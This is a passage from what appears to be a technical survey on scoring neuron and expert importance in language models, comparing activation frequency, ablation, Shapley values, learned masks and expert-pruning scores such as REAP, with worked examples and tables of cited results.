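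Some of this redundancy may come from measuring it with KL divergence. Imagine six neurons that each add 2 to the log-odds of a vowel-initial word, taking the log-odds from −6 to 6. Removing one neuron lowers the word's probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, a KL divergence of 0.01. Removing all six gives a divergence of 5.97. These neurons don't compensate for each other, and a logit difference would give each of them a score of 2. KL divergence makes them look redundant because the probability stays close to 1 when only one is removed. Repeating the 64 tests with a logit difference would show how much of the redundancy remains.

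The search found the six neurons using a gradient score that rates each neuron separately. This probably worked because a neuron only had to rank among the top five in its layer, which it can do with a small score. Keeping only neurons whose individual removal noticeably shifts the prediction would have missed all six.

Other groups are much less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time is enough to find one like this.

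### Compensation by later layers

D and E are both active in the intact model, but a model can also have backups that contribute little until another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such backups in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones about which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

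One study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating that layer. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In their examples, ablating an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

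Compensation on this scale can change how components rank. If a component directly adds 1.0 to the logit and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated, its ablation score is 0.3. It would rank below a component that adds 0.4 and whose loss is not compensated. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

This model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components anyway, which would reward robustness. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies the phenomenon further.

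A low ablation score can also result from erasure, where a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. McGrath and colleagues illustrate how this differs from self-repair with a component that adds an amount u to the output. Under erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the first one adds. Under self-repair, the later component adds nothing while the first one works, and adds u when the first is removed. Removing only the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Removing both lowers the output by u under self-repair but doesn't change it under erasure. A score of zero is therefore accurate for the erased component, which has no net effect, but misleading for a component with a backup.

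Erasure seems to be common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer partly reverses the output of the layer before it. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When they scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's reversal grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer partly supplied it, especially early in the model. They caution that this last effect may be a separate self-repair mechanism.

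Both experiments altered whole layers, and a single neuron has a much smaller effect on the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input, which is closer to the single-neuron case. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the next layer cancelled a change almost completely in some directions and amplified it by about half in others. A neuron whose value weight points in a cancelled direction would have little total effect, however active it is, so multiplying its activation by its output norm would overstate its importance.

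### Shapley values

Since a neuron's effect depends on which others are present, one can average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this. Let V(S) be the output metric when only the neurons in the set S are working. With n neurons in total, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, one can switch the neurons on one at a time, record how much the metric rises when neuron i comes on, and average over all possible orders.

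In half of the orders, D comes before E and raises the metric by 2 on six of the ten task prompts, an average of 1.2 across all ten. In the other half, E is already on and D adds nothing. D's Shapley value is therefore 0.6, and so is E's. The values for A, B and C equal their ablation scores of 0.3, 0.09 and 1.0, and the five values add up to 2.59.

Integrated gradients with all neurons moving together gave the same numbers, but it can disagree with Shapley values. If D had an activation of 2 and E an activation of 4, either would still supply the whole shared term alone. On a prompt where both are active, the Shapley values would be 1 each, but integrated gradients would split the credit in proportion to the activations, giving D 0.67 and E 1.33.

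Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, argue for the Shapley value from its mathematical properties. It is the only score that meets all of the following conditions:

- The scores add up to the network's total performance.
- A neuron that never changes the performance scores zero.
- Neurons that are interchangeable in every combination score the same.
- If a metric is the sum of two others, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

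An exact calculation needs every subset of neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional neuron. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the neurons. They skip the part of each ordering in which too few neurons are working for the network to be useful, and they stop sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the work by a factor of about ten.

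A test of the method used Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, which correspond to the channels in the earlier image experiments. Replacing the outputs of the ten highest-scoring filters with their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing twenty lowered it to 8%. Replacing twenty random filters had no effect. Accuracy was measured over all classes, so the high-scoring filters are important to the network in general, not just to one task.

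The method is hard to apply to a language model's neurons. Testing one random order of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons on 1,000 prompts takes about as many forward passes as ablating every neuron once, which would take more than five days at the rate assumed earlier. In a network with only 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou needed thousands of samples for most filters even with their faster method. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies a related Shapley analysis to the language model Mixtral-8×7B, but there it identifies experts, which are whole feed-forward blocks with many neurons each.

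Even an exact Shapley value doesn't distinguish duplicates from partners. If the shared term were min(D, E), D and E would again score 0.6 each. Each neuron's value also shrinks as the number of duplicates grows. Ten interchangeable neurons that together contribute 1.2 would score 0.12 each, barely more than B.

### Learned masks

Training a mask searches directly for a good group of neurons. The mask gives each neuron a number α between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the neuron's activation and 0 substitutes a replacement value. Gradient descent adjusts all the α values together to preserve performance on the task, while a penalty for each retained neuron pushes the values towards 0.

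Suppose the penalty in the worked example is 0.2 per neuron. C, A and one of the duplicates, D or E, are worth keeping because they add 1.0, 0.3 and 1.2 to the metric. B adds less than its penalty, and the second duplicate adds nothing. The mask finds a small set of neurons that preserves most of the behaviour, but it doesn't list every neuron that takes part. Whether it drops D or E is arbitrary, so a second training run could drop the other one. If α can take fractional values, keeping half of each duplicate is just as good. To check whether a missing neuron is really unimportant, a researcher could train the mask several times, or remove the selected neurons and train it again.

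Masks also have practical problems. A mask keeps a whole number of neurons, so gradient descent has to use an approximation, which can make training unstable. Each penalty also gives a set of neurons of only one size, and the neurons within it aren't ranked.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one mask for all sizes at once and drop the penalty. Every neuron has a score s, which starts at zero. Each training step has four parts:

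1. Choose a random number k of neurons to keep.
2. Set each neuron's α to σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the α values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each neuron's activation mixed with its value on a contrasting prompt, in proportions α and 1 − α.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the output metric.

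The final scores rank the neurons so that the top k should form a good set for any k. The method ranks first on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a task, and the experiments also cover individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Training a separate mask of the older kind for each of a range of sizes took about fifty times as much computation.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come from further training, in which the scores respond to how useful each neuron is alongside the others. Exact duplicates such as D and E would stay tied because they start with equal scores and receive identical updates. Real neurons are never exact duplicates, so one of a nearly identical pair may gradually score higher.

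### Deleting and rescoring

A simpler way to handle interactions is to delete some neurons, rescore the rest, and repeat, as Pochinkov and Schoots did to remove coding ability. They chose this method partly because of the backups that McGrath and colleagues had found. If deleting one neuron makes a backup more active, the next round of scoring can detect it.

The benefit in their experiments was small. They describe iterative pruning as slightly better overall, but in a direct comparison on OPT-1.3B, deleting the neurons in one step was ahead at first by little more than the statistical error. Later, the one-step method gave erratic results, and accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons. One round of scoring may be enough for a researcher who deletes only a few per cent of the neurons.

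Rescoring with activations can't detect duplicates that work side by side. Deleting D leaves E's activation at 2.0, so E's frequency and magnitude scores don't change. Deleting D does raise E's ablation score, from 0 to 1.2.

Whether rescoring after each deletion helps depends on which end of the ranking the researcher starts from. Someone who wants to preserve the task deletes the lowest-scoring neurons first. Once D is deleted, E's score rises, so the researcher knows to keep E, whereas deleting both in one step would lose 1.2. Someone who wants to remove the task deletes the highest-scoring neurons first. They delete C, A and B before either duplicate, so rescoring doesn't reveal the pair until those three are gone.

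### Duplicates and the frequency score

Frequency doesn't lower a neuron's score when another neuron does the same job, which might seem like an advantage here. D and E are each active on 60% of the task prompts, and both keep that score however many copies exist. The table shows the effect of removing the three highest-ranked neurons in the worked example. The last two columns give the average drop in the output metric.

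| Score | Top three | Drop on task | Drop on reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio | B, D, E | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| Zero ablation on task | C, A, B | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| Difference in mean activation | C, D, E | 2.20 | 0.62 |
| Shapley value on task | C, D, E | 2.20 | 0.62 |

Frequency selects both duplicates, which single ablations miss, but removing the neurons it selects damages the task slightly less because they include B and not C. The difference in mean activation selects both duplicates and C. Any score that measures how each neuron responds therefore shares the advantage of selecting duplicates, and frequency is not the best such score in this example.

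Activation frequency, like single-neuron ablation, misses a backup neuron that is silent in the intact model. Suppose neuron G adds 2 to the metric on every prompt, and H fires only when G is missing and then adds the same 2. The frequency scores are 1 for G and 0 for H. Removing either neuron alone leaves the metric unchanged, so both ablation scores are 0. The Shapley value is 1 for each. A researcher can also find H by deleting G and counting again, since H is then active on every prompt. This takes only one more run over the prompts, but it works only if G is among the neurons deleted.

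## Selection frequency in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model selects which of its parts, called experts, to run on each token. Researchers can therefore count how often each expert is selected without first having to define "active", as they must for neurons. These counts are a standard baseline for deciding which experts a task needs, and several papers compare them directly with other scores.

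### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router gives every expert a score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs

y = Σ g_i · f_i

where the sum runs over the selected experts, f_i is the output vector of expert i and g_i is its router weight. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them on each token. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

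An expert's selection frequency is the number of tokens for which the router selects it. An unselected expert contributes exactly zero to the layer's output, so counting selections requires no activation threshold. Because the router selects k experts for every token, the average frequency in a layer with E experts is always k/E of the tokens, or 6.25% in Qwen3-30B.

Most of this research aims to save memory, because all the experts must stay loaded even though few run at a time. Researchers run the model once over a set of texts, score the experts, and delete the lowest-ranked ones in each layer. The router then chooses its k experts from those that remain.

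### The rival formulas

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, express most of the common scores in one formula:

S_j(b, α, β) = (1 / N_j^b) · Σ g_j^α · ‖f_j‖^β

The sum runs over the N_j tokens that select expert j. Setting b to 0 gives a total, and setting it to 1 gives an average over those tokens. The exponents determine whether the router weight and the length of the output vector affect the score.

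| Score | b, α, β | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0, 0, 0 | number of selections |
| Summed router weight | 0, 1, 0 | total of g |
| Summed output norm | 0, 0, 1 | total of ‖f‖ |
| Mean output norm | 1, 0, 1 | average of ‖f‖ |
| Summed weighted norm | 0, 1, 1 | total of g·‖f‖ |
| REAP | 1, 1, 1 | average of g·‖f‖ |

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduces router-weighted expert activation pruning (REAP). The method averages each expert's contribution over the tokens routed to it, because using a total could remove specialists that the router rarely selects but that contribute a lot when selected.

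A more exact score is the error in the layer's output when an expert is deleted. Unlike setting the expert's output to zero, deleting it makes the router select the next-best expert and rescale the weights, so computing the error requires rerouting every affected token for every expert. Liu and colleagues found that the summed weighted norm is a good substitute. In four models, the two scores usually agreed on about 95% or more of the experts, and on roughly 85% in the worst case. The exact error is measured at the layer's output, so it doesn't account for how later layers process the change.

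A small example shows how the scores can disagree. A layer runs two experts on each of 100 tokens, and for simplicity each expert outputs a single number. The router selects expert P on 60 tokens, where P has a weight of 0.2 and outputs 1, and expert Q on 10 other tokens, where Q has a weight of 0.7 and outputs 5. The other expert selected on each of these 70 tokens outputs 2. If P or Q is missing, the replacement outputs 1, with a weight of 0.1 if it replaces P and 0.2 if it replaces Q.

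With P, the layer's output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Without P, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, an error of 0.1. Removing Q lowers the output from 4.1 to 1.8, an error of 2.3.

| Score | P (often selected) | Q (rarely selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 60 | 10 |
| Summed router weight | 12 | 7 |
| Summed output norm | 60 | 50 |
| Mean output norm | 1 | 5 |
| Summed weighted norm | 12 | 35 |
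| REAP | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Summed output error when dropped | 6 | 23 |

Selection frequency ranks expert P first, and P stays first if only the router weight or only the output norm is added to the count. The summed weighted norm and the output error both rank expert Q first.

REAP also ranks Q first, but its average can mislead in the other direction. If one expert has a weighted norm of 4 on a single token and another has 3 on each of 100 tokens, REAP ranks the first higher, although the totals are 4 and 300. How often a task uses an expert affects how much it depends on that expert, so a good score shouldn't necessarily discard frequency.

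### Frequency against its rivals

Lasby and colleagues removed 25% or 50% of the experts in each layer, without retraining. The table shows average scores on two sets of programming problems for four of their models. For these results, they scored the experts on code and related data.

| Model | Removed | Frequency | Summed output norm | REAP | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.1% | 55.8% |
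| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 30.8% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 28.4% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Frequency does as well as the other scores when a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts are removed, but it fails badly in the two largest models. Its weakness also depends on the task. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, frequency averaged 86.5% on mathematics, slightly above REAP's 85.7%.

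Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, scored experts from only 25 examples per domain, each consisting of a prompt and the model's own response. Their score, EASY-EP, is the total over tokens of

g · ‖f‖ · (1 − cos(h, h̃))

where h and h̃ are the residual stream before and after the layer adds the experts' output. The last factor gives more weight to tokens whose representation changes direction. They tested two DeepSeek models with 256 experts per layer on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science, medicine, finance and computer use.

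| Model | Experts kept | Random | Frequency | Summed router weight | EASY-EP | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 17.4% | 31.6% | 56.5% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 45.2% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 128 | 21.8% | 51.4% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 64 | 3.5% | 31.7% | 37.7% | 49.2% | 54.1% |

Frequency clearly beat random selection in three of the four rows but never matched EASY-EP. With 128 experts, R1 and V3 have the same scores to two decimal places for summed router weight on the coding and science benchmarks, and for frequency on the coding benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

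In a separate test on R1 with 64 experts, ranking experts by router weight alone gave a score of 2.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Multiplying the weight by the output norm raised this to 65.3%, and using the full EASY-EP score raised it to 72.8%.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues compared a wider range of scores on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. When they calculated the scores on code data and removed the lowest-scoring half of Qwen3-30B's experts, the model got 70.0% on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems, using either frequency or summed router weight. It got 83.5% using REAP and 85.5% using the summed weighted norm, compared with 87.1% for the full model. When they removed a quarter of the experts, it got 86.2% using frequency and 85.2% using REAP. This fits the view in *FN-Prune* (2026) that frequency predicts the damage from removal well enough when pruning is moderate.

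*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 54 combinations of model, calibration data, benchmark and share of experts removed, with models of up to 122 billion parameters. Frequency came last of five methods in 43 combinations, REAP in five, and the paper's own method in one. That method adds a term for each pair of experts, the average product of their weighted norms on tokens routed to both, and looks for the group whose removal has the lowest total. Because the pair term uses only norms, it can't distinguish experts whose outputs reinforce each other from experts whose outputs cancel.

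### Where the ranking changes

Scores based on the router alone do better on other tasks. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of choosing experts for biomedical tasks in four models with 20 to 35 billion parameters. Removing half of the experts at random lowered text generation performance by 18.8% to 75.1% relative to the full model. Most of the other scores, including frequency and REAP, gave similar results, within 5.2% of each other on generation. The summed output norm often did worse than the rest on multiple-choice questions, trailing EASY-EP by an average of 23.7%. *UMoE* (2026), which prunes models before further training on a domain, likewise found frequency and REAP competitive and the unweighted output norm weaker.

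In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) got better translation results with summed router weight than with REAP. After removing half of the experts, their method scored 0.864 for translation quality in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.844 in Qwen3-30B, on a scale from 0 to 1, while REAP scored 0.801 in both. Part of the gap is explained by their method also keeping more experts in some layers than in others, but in GPT-OSS, summed router weight beat REAP even with equal numbers per layer. At higher pruning rates in Qwen3-30B, REAP did better.

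The best importance score can differ between models even on the same task. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half of the experts from two models and measured the share of 164 programming problems each solved at the first attempt.

| Score used to keep experts | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| REAP | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Mean output norm | 88.4% | 61.0% |
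| Summed router weight | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Contrast ratio of weighted norms | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Random | 31.1% | 9.1% |

In Gemma, summed router weight beat REAP by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.9). When Jha used REAP to remove three quarters of the experts, Qwen still solved 78.7% of the problems, but Gemma solved none. Removing the same share by summed router weight broke Qwen completely. The comparison has no separate result for frequency, but in Qwen, frequency and summed router weight agreed on 94.4% of the experts to keep, so their results would probably have been close.

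Jha also tried to measure the experts' effects directly in Qwen. In each of 2,000 pairs of runs on the same tokens, one run switched off a random half of the experts and the other run switched off the rest. An expert's importance was the average difference in loss between the two runs. Two halves of the data gave almost unrelated rankings of the experts, with a correlation of 0.05. Their top-64 lists had 16.7 experts in common on average, compared with 16 expected by chance. This method of estimating the effects failed, but ablating each expert separately might work better.

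### Compressing a model or locating a task's experts

These experiments test which experts can be removed from a model. When compressing a model for general use, the goal is to preserve every ability, while for a coding model it is to preserve whatever is important for coding, including experts that are important for all text. Finding the experts specific to a task is a different problem because it excludes those general-purpose experts.

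For general compression, frequency depends too heavily on the texts used for scoring. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts after counting selections on general web text, and the model's EvalPlus score fell from 87.1% to zero. When they counted selections on code instead, the score was 86.2%. The mean output norm gave 86.8% even when computed on web text. They therefore recommend using frequency and router weight only when the future task is known.

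The contrast ratio's poor result in Qwen has a similar explanation. Jha divided each expert's importance on code by its importance on general text. Experts that handle syntax and formatting for every input have a ratio near 1, so many of them were deleted. In the five-neuron example, neuron A would be deleted for the same reason, although the task metric depends on it. The ratio can still be a good way to identify what is specific to code, even if it is a poor way to choose what a model must keep.

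Experiments on locating experts usually compare tasks. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) subtracts an expert's selection frequency on baseline text from its frequency on a language or task. For Qwen3, it sets a threshold of 0.3 on this difference, so an expert that the router selects for 45% of a task's tokens and 10% of baseline tokens would qualify. The threshold is needed only to choose experts from the ranking, not to count how often the router selects them.

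Dong and colleagues tested whether such experts are specific to their domain. In DeepSeek-R1, they removed the experts that ranked in the top 128 of a layer for one domain but not for the others. Removing the mathematics experts lowered the mathematics score by 9.8 points, and the corresponding drops were 6.6 points for coding and 11.8 for science. Each removal changed scores in the other domains by at most 2.3 points. This is good evidence of specificity, but they ranked experts by summed router weight, so the results don't show that ranking by frequency would find the same experts.

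The selected experts were also consistent. Five coding examples were enough to find over 90% of the top 128, and the sets from four mathematics competitions overlapped by more than 84%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

An expert can respond to a domain without having much effect on the model's output. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore distinguishes "domain" experts, which it identifies from the entropy of their activity, from "driver" experts, which it identifies from their causal effect on the output.

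### From experts to neurons

As with neurons, a count leaves out the size of each contribution. P resembles neuron B, which fires often but weakly, and Q resembles neuron C. The closest neuron equivalent of the weighted norm is activation times output norm, since both measure how far a component moves the residual stream.

REAP's advantage over frequency doesn't show that activation times output norm would be better than frequency for scoring neurons. Pruning succeeds if it hardly changes a layer's output in any direction, and norms bound that change. Finding the neurons behind a particular answer also depends on whether their output points towards that answer. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments on single predictions, activation times output norm did far worse than scores that used gradients.

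Experts are also far fewer and larger than neurons. Qwen3.6-35B has 40 layers of 256 experts, or 10,240 in total, and each expert contains 512 neurons. The router's selection of an expert doesn't show which of those 512 neurons mattered.

Experts in a mixture-of-experts model compete, since selecting one excludes another, and when an expert is missing, a replacement runs. Neurons in an ordinary feed-forward layer do not compete this way, because every neuron runs on every token. One could count how often a neuron is among the k largest contributors in its layer, but the researcher would have to choose k, whereas a mixture-of-experts architecture specifies it.

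Training usually includes a load-balancing loss, which penalises the model for using some experts much more than others. This pushes frequencies towards k/E on the training data, so an expert may run often partly because training spread tokens across the experts. Tseng and colleagues note that usage is still very uneven.

If balancing gave all the experts in a layer equal frequencies on general text, dividing each expert's task frequency by its general frequency wouldn't change their order, so raw task frequency would rank them exactly as a contrast ratio does. Neurons aren't balanced this way, so excluding ones like A still requires a reference set.

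## What a score must show to outperform frequency

Few experiments directly compare activation frequency with other importance scores on language-model neurons. Other scores have outperformed frequency most clearly on the channels of image networks and the experts of large mixture-of-experts models. Most papers that favour gradients or learned masks for language-model neurons did not include frequency in their comparisons.

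For a convincing comparison, researchers have to check several properties separately, because a score can do well on one and badly on another. The score should identify the right neurons in cases where they are already known. Removing the neurons it ranks highest should harm performance on the task more than on other tasks, and more than removing random neurons does. The ranking should also hold up on new examples of the task.

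### Neurons with a known answer

An ablation experiment can't show which neurons a score has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by writing new information into neurons they had selected. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly selected 1% or 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons and trained only the value weights of those neurons until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of the selected neurons that appeared among a score's top-ranked neurons.

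Chang and colleagues tested activation times output norm, integrated gradients, zero ablation of one neuron at a time, and two kinds of learned mask, called Slimming and Hard Concrete. The masks did best. After they wrote a sentence into 0.1% of the neurons, the top 0.5% of Hard Concrete's ranking contained more than 80% of those neurons in three of the four models. A random 0.5% would contain about 0.5% of them. Integrated gradients and zero ablation performed similarly and usually beat activation times output norm, although activation times output norm beat integrated gradients in the Pythia models at the 0.1% setting. Taking the top neurons from each layer gave higher recall than ranking all the model's neurons together, which fits Amjad and colleagues' warning about pooling layers.

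This test would be biased against frequency. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights, but Chang and colleagues changed only output weights. In the lowest layer they changed, every neuron fires as it did before. In later layers, activations change only because the residual stream has changed. Since the neurons were chosen at random, counting activations would detect almost nothing. A fairer version would train the input weights as well.

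*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is circular to skip the injection and treat the neurons that a trusted method has already found as the right answer, because this measures only whether two methods agree. Shilov and colleagues' check of their gradient score against known addition neurons has this limitation.

Boglioni and colleagues built a larger test by training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Each group's details could change only its own random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers, while ordinary text could change every weight. This mixture resembles normal training more closely than Chang and colleagues' method does. But it can't grade neuron scores directly, because each neuron has so many thousands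 of weights that practically every neuron in the affected layers contains some from every group.

### Text the model has already memorised

Chang and colleagues also tested the scores on text that the models had memorised during their original training. For each passage, they set the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons in each layer to zero and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They repeated the measurement on the other memorised passages, where accuracy ideally would not change. The table shows the average drops in accuracy in percentage points.

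| Score | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete mask | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming mask | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
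| Activation times output norm | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In all three models, removing the neurons selected by integrated gradients damaged the target passage more, and the other passages less, than removing those selected by activation times output norm. This is good evidence against ranking neurons by the size of their contribution to a single passage. It is weaker evidence against contrast scores, since comparison with a reference set might have excluded neurons that also mattered for the other passages.

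The masks erased the most, but in the Pythia models they also did the most harm to other passages. In Pythia-2.8B, Hard Concrete did about 5 times as much damage to the target passage as to others, compared with 14 times for integrated gradients. A researcher might therefore prefer the mask for deleting a passage and integrated gradients for finding neurons specific to it.

Zero ablation measures each neuron's effect directly, but it was never the best method for choosing a group of neurons to remove. Chang and colleagues conclude that individual effects don't reliably predict what happens when many neurons are removed together. They attribute the masks' success to learning about many neurons together.

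Removing the neurons for one postal address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the scores were imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related text, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Every score in the table beat random selection by a factor of at least 50 on the target passage, so beating random neurons is a low bar. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests its magnitude contrast only against random neurons.

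### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a public benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced. It covers naming the recipient of a gift, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

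A method has to rank the parts of the model, usually the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Mueller and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of the connections, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 100%. At each size they replace everything else with its value on a matched prompt and compute the faithfulness f, the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for neurons. The main measure of error is

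∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of connections kept. A perfect method scores 0. Testing many sizes prevents a method from winning because of one convenient cut-off. But the integral gives most of its weight to large circuits. A method could fail completely on circuits smaller than 10% of the model and still score about 0.1, provided its larger circuits were perfect. Someone looking for 1% of the neurons should look at the small sizes separately.

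The average error over the eleven combinations of task and model was 0.07 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.08 for attribution patching and 0.72 for random rankings. The information flow routes method rates a connection by how similar one part's output is to the next part's input, instead of estimating effects. Its average error was 0.61, and it did worse than random in three of the eleven cases.

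Patching every connection exactly, which is feasible only in the smaller models, gave an error of 0.02 on the gift task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict combined effects. Measuring single effects more exactly therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

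Later work added other strong methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, although it tied with plain attribution patching. In 2026, the learned mask from *Matryoshka Attribution* took first place.

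Mueller and colleagues do not include frequency as a baseline, and it would be hard to add. A connection between two blocks has no activation of its own to count. The benchmark also accepts rankings of single entries in a block's output, but those entries come after W_out, where positive values have no special meaning.

### Harm to the task and harm to everything else

Li and Subramani tested whether the parts that a score selects are specific to a task. They ran five small models on addition, Boolean logic, the gift task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they used integrated gradients and RelP separately to select neurons and components (whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks).

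The specificity gap for task A is the accuracy A loses from removing its own set, minus the average accuracy A loses from removing the set of each of the other five tasks. A gap of zero means that removing another task's set harms A as much, on average, as removing its own. Reuse is the share of the parts selected for a single example that also belong to the task's overall set.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
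|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The components were largely the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients selected the same 17 components for all six tasks, including 14 feed-forward blocks. But the neuron sets barely overlapped, except between the two sets of science questions. Removing a task's own neurons generally hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, though removing the gift task's neurons left its accuracy unchanged.

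Li and Subramani compared each set with a control of the same size and mix of component types, drawn at random from outside the set. They defined necessity as the extra accuracy lost when they removed the chosen set instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Neuron sets generally had higher necessity than component sets, though it was low for Boolean logic and the gift task. Without the specificity test, the component sets for addition and science would have looked like good explanations of those tasks.

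All these results came from zero ablation, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests with mean ablation. For neurons, the specificity gaps under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.93 when integrated gradients supplied the scores and at 0.85 when RelP did. The finding therefore doesn't depend on zero being a neutral value.

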